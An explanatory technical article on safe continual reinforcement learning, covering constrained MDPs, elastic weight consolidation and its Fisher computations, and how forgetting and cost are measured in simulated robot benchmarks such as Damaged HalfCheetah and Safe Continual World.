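# Regularisation methods for safe continual reinforcement learning

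## What forgetting and safety constraints mean in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In continual reinforcement learning, the agent learns a sequence of changing tasks, and earlier tasks may return. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harmful behaviour. Regularisation methods for safe continual reinforcement learning add a penalty to the training loss so that learning a new task does less damage to the behaviour, including safe behaviour, that the agent learned on earlier tasks.

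Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, trained a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and has to stay below a speed limit. After a million training steps, the robot loses its back leg and has to learn to crawl instead of walk. A million steps later the leg is restored, as it would be after a repair. An operator would now want the robot to walk as well as it did before the accident and to keep to the speed limit. Neither is guaranteed, because the robot's control network has just been trained for a million steps on a different body.

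Each period of fixed conditions is a task, so the intact robot is one task and the robot without its back leg is another. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same group at Vanderbilt University, gives the example of a Mars rover that drives back onto terrain it has crossed before. The rover should not have to learn that terrain again, and it certainly should not tip over while doing so.

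### How the agent learns

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state $s$ (here the angles and speeds of the robot's joints), it assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ (the torques on those joints), written $\pi(a|s)$. A neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means changing the network's weights.

The agent's aim is a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how fast their value shrinks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The expected discounted total from state $s$ is the value of the policy:

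$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r(s_i, a_i) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Most of the algorithms discussed here train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. The algorithm compares what happened after an action with the critic's estimate to calculate the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average from that state. The actor then gives more probability to actions with a positive advantage.

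*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of this kind. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several training passes over the batch, discards it and collects another. To stop those passes from changing the policy too much, PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1, the version with this clipping averaged 0.82 and the version with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

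The algorithm can still forget quickly, because it limits only how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. Many small updates in the same direction can change the network as much as one large update. Once the leg has come off, every batch contains only crawling, so no gradient pushes the network to keep the old gait.

### Safety as a limit on cost

The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides the reward, the environment returns a cost $C(s,a)$ at every step. For the walking robot the cost is 1 on any step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises reward as before, but only among policies whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

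$$\max_\pi V_\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{C}_\pi(s) \le d$$

Here $V^C_\pi$ is $V_\pi$ with cost in place of reward. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons for keeping the cost separate from the reward instead of subtracting it. First, a designer who knows how much hazard is acceptable cannot work out in advance what size of penalty will produce it. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too severe a penalty may stop it learning anything. Second, a fixed trade-off that gives a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safety during training. A limit on the cost states the requirement in the units the designer cares about, though someone still has to choose the limit.

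The CMDP limit applies to an expectation, which makes it a soft constraint. Suppose the limit is 25 violations per episode (one run of the environment). Nine spotless episodes and one with 250 violations meet it exactly. Something like this happens in practice. *Saute RL*, a paper that proposes a stricter method, reports how cost was distributed across training episodes on a simulated benchmark called Car Goal, and *Saute RL* (2022) gives these figures for an unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones, both of which this section describes below:

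| Algorithm | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |

The PID-Lagrangian method cut the average cost by almost a third, but the cost threshold for its worst 1% of episodes was higher than the unconstrained agent's. These numbers come from the developers of a competing method and may be biased, although the developers describe significant efforts to tune the PID-Lagrangian baseline. Even allowing for some bias, a reviewer can learn little about the bad episodes from the average cost alone.

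A hard constraint allows no violations. Ray and colleagues list intermediate forms between soft and hard constraints: a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, a limit on the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, or a separate limit in every state. Both Vanderbilt studies use soft constraints. The 2026 paper names rocket engine control as a case where soft constraints would be inadequate, and notes that under a hard constraint, it would be essential never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

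### The combined problem

In their 2026 paper Coursey and colleagues put the two concerns into one formal definition. Write $\tau$ for the current task, $\kappa$ for any earlier one, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ for the optimal policy that the agent obtained on task $\kappa$. With one cost per task, safe continual reinforcement learning means finding the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s)$$

subject to

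$$V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa$$

$$V^{C,(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \le d^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for every earlier task and the current one}$$

and both conditions have to hold from every state. In words: earn as much as possible on the task at hand; on every past task, earn no more than $\epsilon$ less than the policy that was optimal there; and on all tasks, past and present, keep expected cost within the limit. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is in units of reward, so a value that is strict for one robot may be lax for another.

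The 2025 paper defined the problem more loosely, with one cost function for all tasks and no explicit condition on forgetting. The later definition lets each task have its own cost and limit. Both papers assume that conditions change abruptly and that the agent knows when they do, so that a failure can be attributed to the learning method rather than to a separate change detector.

The definition's condition on past reward is relative. The true optimum is unknown in an experiment, so the agent's reward on a past task is compared with what its own earlier policy achieved, and an agent that learned the task badly can meet the condition more easily. The cost condition is absolute, because its limit stays the same however badly the agent did before.

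The definition also requires a single policy for all tasks. This is possible only if the current task can be identified from the state or if the same behaviour works on every task. Coursey and colleagues found in 2025 that under milder changes, such as different mass or friction, the agent could learn one policy that solved every task, so no continual method was needed. They removed legs instead, so that each task would need a different policy.

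The hardest part is that the agent cannot check the conditions on past tasks while it trains on a new one. A robot training with a missing leg collects no data on how well it would walk with both. Any practical method therefore needs something it can compute during training as a substitute for performance on past tasks. Regularisation methods use how much the network has changed.

### Stability and plasticity

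Stability is a network's ability to retain what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. They conflict because both depend on the same weights. In their survey *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) trace forgetting to this conflict: without some protection, training changes the weights that were optimal for earlier tasks to suit the current one, and the damage is worst when the new task needs very different internal representations. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Freezing every weight after a robot learns to walk would preserve that skill but prevent it from learning to crawl. Ordinary PPO is near the other extreme, since it can learn new tasks but does little to preserve earlier ones.

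Researchers have developed three main families of remedy:

- Regularisation penalises changes that would disturb earlier behaviour, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does by protecting the weights that mattered most on past tasks.
- Replay stores experience from earlier tasks and mixes it into later training, at the price of storage that grows with the number of tasks and, in fields such as healthcare, possible privacy problems.
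- Network expansion adds new parts to the network for new tasks and so avoids overwriting the old ones, though the network keeps growing.

None of these protects safety by default. They preserve whatever behaviour the agent had, and if the agent was speeding, they preserve speeding.

### Algorithms that enforce a cost limit

Three algorithms from safe reinforcement learning serve as comparisons in the later experiments. None of them has any mechanism for remembering earlier tasks.

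*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method that chooses each update to increase reward while keeping the new policy's estimated cost within the limit. CPO also caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ, because the cost estimate is reliable only close to the old policy.

Lagrangian PPO (PPO-Lag) turns the cost limit into a penalty by subtracting the cost objective, times a multiplier, from the PPO objective. The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it, so the algorithm sets the size of the penalty automatically.

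CPPO-PID keeps the penalty but replaces the rule for the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier then responds to the current violation, the accumulated past violation and any rise in cost since the last update.

The PID version addresses a defect in plain PPO-Lag, whose multiplier adds up past violations. The multiplier keeps growing while cost is above the limit, so it is still high when cost gets back down. The policy then overcorrects, the multiplier shrinks, and cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as the typical oscillation of a badly tuned integral controller, and showed that adding proportional and derivative terms damps it.

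CPO comes with a theorem, which sounds reassuring until one puts numbers in. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update the expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\; A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the cap on KL divergence and $A_{\max}$ is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from taking one action by the new policy and then following the old. Take $\delta = 0.01$, the value in the 2026 Vanderbilt experiments, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The permitted overshoot is then about 1,400 times $A_{\max}$. If $A_{\max}$ is only 0.1, that makes 140, while a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. So at these settings the bound excludes nothing, and the case for CPO has to rest on experiments. Those disagree. Ray and colleagues found that CPO did poorly next to Lagrangian methods on their Safety Gym benchmark,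 whereas the 2025 Vanderbilt study picked CPO as its only safe baseline because a later benchmark had found it more stable than PPO-Lag.

### Remembering a skill and remembering a limit

The 2025 experiment on the two-legged robot shows that preventing forgetting and keeping the agent safe are separate problems. Over repeated visits to the intact robot, PPO with EWC lost on average 26% of its reward between one visit and the next, while CPO lost 47%. But the total cost per visit was about 25,000 for PPO with EWC and about 790 for CPO. With five random seeds, the forgetting figures are noisy, but the costs differ by a factor of about 30. EWC did roughly what it was designed to do by helping to preserve a fast gait, but that gait had been over the speed limit all along because PPO's training signal did not include cost.

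CPO failed in the opposite way. It kept cost low on the current task but lost much of its skill on the others, which is unsurprising because its constraint applies only to the current task. Its low cost is not good evidence that it remembered the limit, because forgetting a skill can also lower cost. For example, a robot that has forgotten how to walk cannot exceed a speed limit.

The robotic arm experiment in the 2026 study is a cleaner test because its cost does not depend on speed. The arm performs a series of household tasks with a coffee mug in its way, and the cost measures how far the mug tips. When the task changed from closing a faucet to pushing a button, CPO's cost jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the arm returned to the button task later. The paper attributes both spikes to CPO forgetting its safety constraint. That seems right for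 the second spike, but the first is harder to call forgetting, since the arm had never pushed the button before and may have failed to apply what it had learned about the mug to a new movement.

Safe EWC, which trains PPO with EWC on the reward minus a multiple of the cost, showed no such spikes. Its low completion rate may partly explain this. It completed only 14% of its tasks on average, against 85% for CPO, and an arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug.

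## Setting up the task sequence, the safety limit and the measurements

In a badly planned experiment, an agent that remembers a safety limit can look the same as one that is too unskilled to break it. Before training starts, the experimenter has to decide which tasks to use and in what order, how often each one returns, what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable, what information the agent gets about task changes, and what to record. If no task ever returns and nobody saved the intermediate policies, it is impossible to measure later how much the agent forgot.

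This section uses the three benchmarks that Coursey and colleagues built for their 2026 study as example set-ups. One of them, Damaged HalfCheetah, uses the two-legged robot described earlier.

| | Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity | Damaged Ant Velocity | Safe Continual World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Two-legged runner | Four-legged crawler | Arm with a gripper |
| Tasks | Intact; no back leg; no front leg | Intact; no back legs; no front legs | Close a faucet; push a button; close a drawer |
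| Order | Intact, back, intact, front, back, intact, front, intact | Same as HalfCheetah | Faucet, button, drawer, then all three again |
| Steps per stretch | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Cost per step | 1 above 3.2096 m/s, otherwise 0 | 1 above 2.6222 m/s, otherwise 0 | Tilt of a coffee mug in degrees (90 when it lies flat) |

At each step, both running robots receive a reward equal to their forward speed minus a penalty for large torques. The Ant also receives 1 for each step it stays upright, and a small penalty for large contact forces. Each arm task has its own reward function, which guides the arm through the task's stages. The arm's episodes last 500 steps, and the mug starts in a random position that the agent can observe.

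### The order of tasks and the size of the changes

A training curve shows forgetting only when a task returns. In the running benchmarks, the intact body returns three times, after gaps of 1, 2 and 1 million steps. Each damaged body returns once, after 2 million steps, as does each arm task, after 4 million. With five random seeds, the forgetting figure for each damaged body or arm task is therefore based on five observations.

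Forgetting can also be measured without repeat visits. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark from which the mug experiment derives, tests the agent on old tasks directly. It takes the success rate on a task when its training ends and subtracts the success rate on that task at the end of the whole sequence. This is easy in simulation but may be impossible on a physical machine. If a robot has since lost a leg, for example, its original walk can't be tested again.

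Wołczyk and colleagues typically ran 20 seeds and checked that their findings held under a different task order and in a longer sequence. Each Vanderbilt benchmark has one fixed order, so some apparent effects of an algorithm may instead be due to the task sequence.

Forgetting requires tasks that demand different actions in the same state, so the changes between tasks have to be large. This is why Coursey and colleagues (2025) removed limbs instead of changing mass or friction. If the gait that suits a robot of normal weight also works when the robot is 10% heavier, training on the heavier robot keeps rewarding that gait. The robot then retains the old skill without a penalty on changing the network, and adding one can only slow learning.

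A simple check is to train an agent on each task separately and run it, unchanged, on the others. If the loss of reward is within the tolerance $\epsilon$ and the cost stays within its limit, an ordinary safe algorithm will probably be enough. Judging by how similar the tasks look is less reliable. Wołczyk and colleagues note that tasks that seem similar to people often do not help each other in training, and they measured the transfer between every pair of their tasks before choosing an order.

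Tasks can also be too hard for a study of forgetting, because an agent that never learns a task has nothing to forget. Coursey and colleagues first tried the ten-task sequence from Continual World, but found that PPO-style algorithms could not reliably solve most of the tasks in the available time, even with no safety cost and no task changes. They cut the sequence to three tasks that earlier work had shown to be learnable, all of which involve moving the arm forward to push something.

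### What the agent knows about a change

An experiment can signal a task change to the learning algorithm, the policy, or both. EWC's algorithm needs the signal because, at the end of each task, it saves a copy of the weights and estimates how important each one was. Both Vanderbilt studies provide this signal. A label naming the current task lets a policy act differently in states that otherwise look the same. Coursey and colleagues list no such label among the observations, but a robot that loses a leg also loses that leg's sensor readings, which may be enough for the policy to identify the task.

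Continual World gives each task its own output layer. Training on the drawer task does not change the faucet task's output layer, so that layer cannot forget. Forgetting scores from such a set-up are not comparable with those from a network that shares every layer across tasks.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) used two small grid worlds, one that includes a task label in the agent's observation and one that doesn't. In Frozen Lake, which has the label, the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, which has no label, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples move between tasks. They expect the version without a label to be harder, but the two games differ in too many other ways for the results to isolate the label's effect.

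In a real deployment, the agent may not be told when the task changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies a simulated car merging into traffic, where the agent works from an estimate of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. But the estimator reads these conditions from the simulator, which is much easier than inferring them on a real road.

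### The cost function and its limit

A cost of 0 or 1 per step measures how long the robot exceeds the speed limit, but not by how much. A robot slightly over the limit for a whole episode therefore gets a higher total cost than one that moves at twice the limit for half the episode. This is acceptable if every violation is equally bad, but it understates the risk of fast violations if the danger grows with speed.

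The mug's cost is graded, but knocking the mug over does not end the episode, so the cost of one accident depends mostly on when it happens. A mug that falls flat at step 100 and stays down adds 90 at each of the remaining 400 steps, or 36,000 in total, while one that falls at step 490 adds only 900. The total therefore mixes the number of spills with their timing, and a few early accidents can dominate the average. It would help to also report the share of episodes in which the mug tips past some fixed angle.

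The limit has to be in the same units as the quantity it limits. Coursey and colleagues used a limit of 25 for CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID on every benchmark, a value they took from an earlier version of the running task. In HalfCheetah, whose standard episodes last 1,000 steps, this limit allows speeding for 2.5% of the time. They kept 25 for the arm because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees tolerable.

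But the limit in a CMDP applies to accumulated cost. Holding the mug at 25 degrees for a full 500-step episode would accumulate a cost of 12,500, and a single step at that angle reaches the limit. If the software compares the episode's total with the limit, as the usual implementation does, the arm's limit is about 500 times stricter than its stated reason implies. This may partly explain the very low success rates of PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID on the arm, though CPO had the same limit and completed most of its tasks.

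The experimenter must also decide whether the limit should change with the task. On HalfCheetah the same speed limit applies to every body, and a damaged robot rarely reaches it. PPO, which ignores cost, averaged a total cost of about 20,000 per visit on the intact robot and about 900 with the front leg missing. The stretches without a leg therefore test memory of walking and crawling much more than safety. A damaged machine arguably should have a lower limit, which the formal definition of 2026 allows. Tomashevskiy takes this approach, keeping the goal of avoiding collisions fixed while letting the required following distance grow when denser traffic is expected.

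### Measuring reward and forgetting

For a given task, let $R_{\text{leave}}$ be the average reward per episode over the last 20 episodes before the task changes, $R_{\text{return}}$ the average over the first 20 episodes when the task next comes back, and $R_{\text{first}}$ the average when the agent first met the task. Coursey and colleagues report $R_{\text{leave}}$ as the final reward and define

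$$\text{forgetting} = R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{return}}$$

$$\text{normalised forgetting} = \frac{\text{mean forgetting}}{|R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{first}}|}$$

If an agent earns 0 when it first tries a task, 2,000 when it leaves and 1,400 when it returns, its forgetting is 600. Its normalised forgetting is 600/2,000 = 0.3, so it lost 30% of what it had learned. A negative value means the agent did better on its return than when it left, because training on another task helped.

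Final reward is the easiest of these measures to misread. It is measured just before the task changes, after a million or more steps of practice on that task, so an agent that forgets everything and relearns it on each visit is not penalised. On the running robots, a high final reward can also be direct evidence that the agent exceeded the speed limit. A HalfCheetah that never exceeds 3.2096 m/s cannot earn more than about 3,210 in 1,000 steps, so PPO must have broken the limit to average 3,892 on the intact robot. For the arm, the study reports the rate of task completion instead, since an arm can collect more reward without completing more tasks. But this rate is a running average over training, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up succeeding every time.

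Agents that learned little can get good forgetting scores. On HalfCheetah, an experience replay method had the lowest normalised forgetting, 0.173, but also by far the lowest final reward. CPPO-PID on the arm is a more extreme case. It scored −0.618, which looks like a large improvement between visits, yet it completed about 1% of its tasks. Its success rate changed by no more than 0.01 on average on any of the three tasks, and dividing that tiny change by a tiny range produced the large negative score.

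The 2025 study had the same trouble in a worse form, because it divided by the reward on leaving:

$$\text{forget percentage} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{return}}}{|R_{\text{leave}}|}$$

Safe EWC scored −507.2% on the intact Ant. The Ant learned slowly, so its reward was still low at the end of its early visits to this task, and it improved while training on damaged bodies. An Ant whose reward rose from 100 to 607 between visits would get this score, although the gain of 507 is less than a fifth of the 2,881 the agent eventually earned. In 2026, Coursey and colleagues ran the same method with somewhat different settings and reported a gain of 198 in reward units on the intact Ant. The percentage can also exceed 100. CPO averaged 108% on HalfCheetah without its front leg, which is possible only if the reward was negative on some of the agent's later visits to that task.

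Averaging over tasks also hides losses. In 2026, Safe EWC lost 783 in reward on the Ant body without front legs, about 28% of its final reward there, yet its normalised forgetting on the Ant was only 0.051. Gains on the other two bodies offset about 40% of the loss, and averaging over three tasks reduced the remainder further. A reviewer should ask for the raw change on each task, alongside the rewards when the agent leaves the task and when it returns.

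Averaging the return measurement over twenty HalfCheetah episodes takes 20,000 steps, and if training continues during them, the agent may recover part of a lost skill before the average is complete. The 2025 study used only the first episode, which leaves less time for relearning but makes the figure noisier. Evaluating a frozen copy of the policy over many episodes before training resumes would avoid both problems.

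### Measuring cost and retained safety

Both Vanderbilt studies measure safety by total cost. If the agent visits a task $N$ times and $c_t$ is the cost at training step $t$ on that task, then

$$\text{total cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t c_t$$

A slow robot scores well on total cost. On HalfCheetah, the experience replay agent had a total cost of 667, a tenth of the total for PPO with EWC. Coursey and colleagues attribute this largely to the agent's failure to learn to run. Total cost is therefore informative only when comparing agents with similar reward, or when reported with a figure such as violations per metre travelled.

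The published totals are also hard to interpret as counts. According to the 2025 paper, the sum runs over every training step. PPO with EWC ended its visits to the intact HalfCheetah with an average reward of 4,690, which over 1,000 steps implies an average speed of at least 4.69 m/s. The cheetah must have exceeded the speed limit for much of each episode, so a million steps should produce hundreds of thousands of violations, but the reported total is about 25,000. The software probably added up averages that it logged at intervals. Ratios between algorithms are still meaningful if all of them were logged the same way.

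Even a perfect count would combine violations on return with those during the rest of the visit, so it would not isolate what the agent remembered. Suppose two agents each spend 1,000 episodes on a task they have seen before. The first has a cost of 18.5 in every episode, as it did when it last left the task. The second had a cost of 10 per episode when it left, but has a cost of 180 for the first 50 episodes after it returns and 10 for the rest. Both have a total cost of 18,500 and an average below the limit of 25, although the second agent had forgotten how to stay within the limit.

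*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own experience, warns that an agent can retain its performance on a task without retaining its safety. Testing for this needs a counterpart to forgetting that uses cost:

$$\text{cost forgetting} = C_{\text{return}} - C_{\text{leave}}$$

Here $C_{\text{leave}}$ is the average cost per episode just before the agent leaves a task, and $C_{\text{return}}$ is the average when it comes back, preferably measured with training paused. In the example above, the steady agent scores 0 and the other scores 170. Both costs should be reported with the score, because an agent that always speeds also scores 0. The reward on return should be reported too, because an agent that has forgotten how to move may score below 0.

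Neither Vanderbilt study tabulates this difference. The 2026 paper bases its claim that CPO forgets its safety constraint on plots of cost around two task changes for the arm. Its task-by-task tables give forgetting for reward or success but not for cost. The survey says a related method, Safe Continual Domain Adaptation (Josifovski and colleagues, 2025), kept average costs under control in robot experiments, but an average, like a total, can hide a spike in cost when the agent returns to a task.

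Anisimov and colleagues come closest, but they measure safety rates instead of costs. Their trajectory safety rate is the share of episodes without an unsafe action. In Frozen Lake, the rate on the original task fell by 0.40, from 1.00 before the agent adapted to new holes to 0.60 after it adapted with EWC. The standard deviation across the ten seeds was 0.49, which is what six always-safe agents and four always-unsafe ones would produce. The average reward of 0.30 suggests that only three of the ten agents still reached the goal, so about half of the safe agents did not reach it.

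They also report the critical-state safety rate, which is the share of dangerous states in which the policy's preferred action is safe. A state is dangerous if at least one available action could lead to harm on the next step. In Poisoned Apple this rate fell from 1.00 to 0.93 under EWC while the trajectory rate stayed at 1.00, because the agent's unsafe choices were in states off its usual route. Cost forgetting would not have detected them either. Nobody can list every dangerous state of a running robot, but an experimenter can save a few hundred states close to the speed limit during the first visit and restart the simulator from them when the task returns.

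## Choosing and computing the penalty on change

A penalty on how much the network changes needs a measure of change. The simplest one is the distance between the current weights and the anchor, the copy of the weights that the algorithm saved when the earlier task ended. Write $\theta_i$ for the current value of weight $i$, $\theta^*_i$ for its anchored value and $L_B$ for the ordinary training loss on the new task. With an L2 penalty, the total loss is

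$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, like a spring. The pull is zero at the start of the new task and grows in proportion to the weight's distance from its old value. The number $\lambda$ sets the spring's stiffness, which is the same for every weight.

Penalising changes to all weights equally can make a new task hard to learn. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to read handwritten digits, then to read the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed pattern. With an L2 penalty, the network kept much of its skill on the original digits but could not learn the shuffled ones properly, because the penalty restricted weights that hardly mattered to the old task as much as those that mattered most. Their method,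 EWC, gives a larger penalty for changing weights that matter more to the old task.

### Deriving the EWC penalty

EWC relies on the fact that a large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights. Some setting that solves the new task therefore probably lies close to the one that solved the old task. To decide which directions are safe to move in, Kirkpatrick and colleagues start from probability. If $D_A$ is the data from the old task and $D_B$ is independent data from the new one, Bayes' rule gives

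$$\log p(\theta|D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term, the posterior, contains everything the old data can contribute. It describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after the old task. Training on the old task finds the peak of this distribution, $\theta^*$, but not its shape.

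The Laplace approximation fills in the shape with a Gaussian centred on the peak. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so apart from a constant

$$-\log p(\theta|D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum of the loss equals the matrix of second derivatives. A large entry on its diagonal means that the old loss rises steeply when that weight moves. EWC keeps only those diagonal entries, $F_i$, and minimises

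$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added $\lambda$ to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and chose its value by search.

A small example shows the effect. Take two weights, both anchored at 1, and a new task that pulls both towards 3 with a loss of $(\theta-3)^2/2$ each. Let $\lambda = 10$, with $F = 4$ for the first weight and $F = 0.1$ for the second. Each weight settles where the two pulls balance:

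$$(\theta-3) + 10F(\theta-1) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{3+10F}{1+10F}$$

The important weight stops at 43/41, or about 1.05, while the unimportant one moves halfway, to 2.0. An L2 penalty with the same $\lambda$ moves both to about 1.18. The last column of the table gives the estimated damage to the old task, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-1)^2$.

| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | New-task loss | Old-task damage |
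|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.055 |
| L2 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 3.31 | 0.068 |

EWC does better on both tasks here because it mostly changes the weight that the old task hardly uses. This assumes that the Fisher values are right.

The derivation fits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. A classifier's loss is the negative log probability of its data, but PPO computes its loss from rewards and advantages. The posterior argument is therefore more of an analogy for a policy, and the link to KL divergence described below gives a better reason to use the Fisher matrix.

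### Computing the importances in a policy network

In the algorithm of Coursey and colleagues, the computation takes five steps at the end of each task:

1. Save a copy of the actor's weights as $\theta^*$.
2. Run this saved policy on the task it has just learned and record $N$ pairs of state and action.
3. For each pair $n$ and each weight $i$, compute $u_{n,i}$, the gradient of the action's log probability with respect to that weight.
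4. Square each gradient, then average over the pairs:

$$F_i \approx \frac{u_{1,i}^2 + u_{2,i}^2 + \dots + u_{N,i}^2}{N}$$

5. Store $F$ and $\theta^*$, and add the penalty to the actor's loss in every later update.

The code has to square the gradients of the log probabilities before averaging them. In any state, these gradients average to exactly zero over actions sampled from the policy, because raising the probability of one action must lower that of others. If the code averages first, the importances will shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

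Robot policies often output a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each motor command. Wołczyk and colleagues derived the Fisher values for this case, which removes the need to sample actions. For one command in one state,

$$F_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 + \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

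and the algorithm sums this over commands and averages it over states. The formula has a practical consequence: if $\sigma$ halves and the derivatives stay the same, every importance quadruples. The same $\lambda$ is thus a much stiffer penalty for a precise policy than for a noisy one. For a deterministic policy, which has no $\sigma$, *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) assumes a fixed one, so only the first term remains.

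The choice of states matters as well. Coursey and colleagues used the task's final episode. Wołczyk and colleagues drew 2,560 examples from the replay buffer, the algorithm's store of past experience, which also contains states from early in training that the finished policy may never visit. A rollout of the final policy avoids this, but it has a weakness for safety. If a robot has learned to stay well below its speed limit, one episode will contain few states near the limit, and the weights that make it slow down there will look unimportant. Adding such states to the sample on purpose would help. (Cost-Fisher EWC changes the average in another way, by giving costly steps less weight.)

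Both groups penalise changes to the actor only. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried EWC on the critic and found that it clearly hurt performance. The critic is needed only during training, to estimate values on the current task, so holding it near its old weights slows its learning for little benefit. But when an old task returns, the critic has to relearn that task's values, and until it does, its poor estimates may make a well-preserved actor worse.

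EWC adds little training time. In the reported experiments, it took 13% more time than training without a penalty and doubled the number of stored parameters. L2 took 12% more time and needed half as much extra storage. Keeping a separate anchor and Fisher estimate for every task takes more time and storage, which online EWC avoids by merging them.

### What the diagonal ignores

The policy network in Continual World has roughly 200,000 weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have about 40 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which loses any information about how weights act together.

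Using only the diagonal of the matrix can block harmless changes and let damaging ones through. Suppose a motor command depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the command unchanged, so the full matrix gives no penalty, but the diagonal version penalises both changes. If both weights rise by 0.1, the full penalty is proportional to $(0.1 + 0.1)^2 = 0.04$, but the diagonal one is proportional to only $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. If the command depended on the sum of a hundred weights and all of them rose by the same amount, the diagonal penalty would be a hundredth of the full one.

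Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned one Atari game. Noise that was smaller on the important weights harmed performance less than equal noise on all weights, so the diagonal carries useful information. They then restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher estimate. The agent's score still fell as much as it had when the noise was smaller on the important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident that some weights are unimportant.

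Wołczyk and colleagues partly guard against this by raising every Fisher value below $10^{-5}$ to that level. With their $\lambda$ of $10^4$, this gives every weight a stiffness of at least 0.1.

### Differences between implementations

Two papers that both report "EWC" may have computed different things. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on image classification, where the network gives each possible class a probability. The exact version computes a squared gradient for every class and weights it by that probability. Cheaper versions use one class per image, which is either drawn from the network's own probabilities or simply the correct label. A version common in software libraries adds up the gradients of a whole batch of images before squaring. The results below are for Split CIFAR-10, a sequence of five two-class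 tasks with small photographs:

| Fisher computation | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6% | 668 |
| Class drawn from the network | 83.8% | 817 |
| Correct label | 83.3% | 817 |
| Correct label, batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

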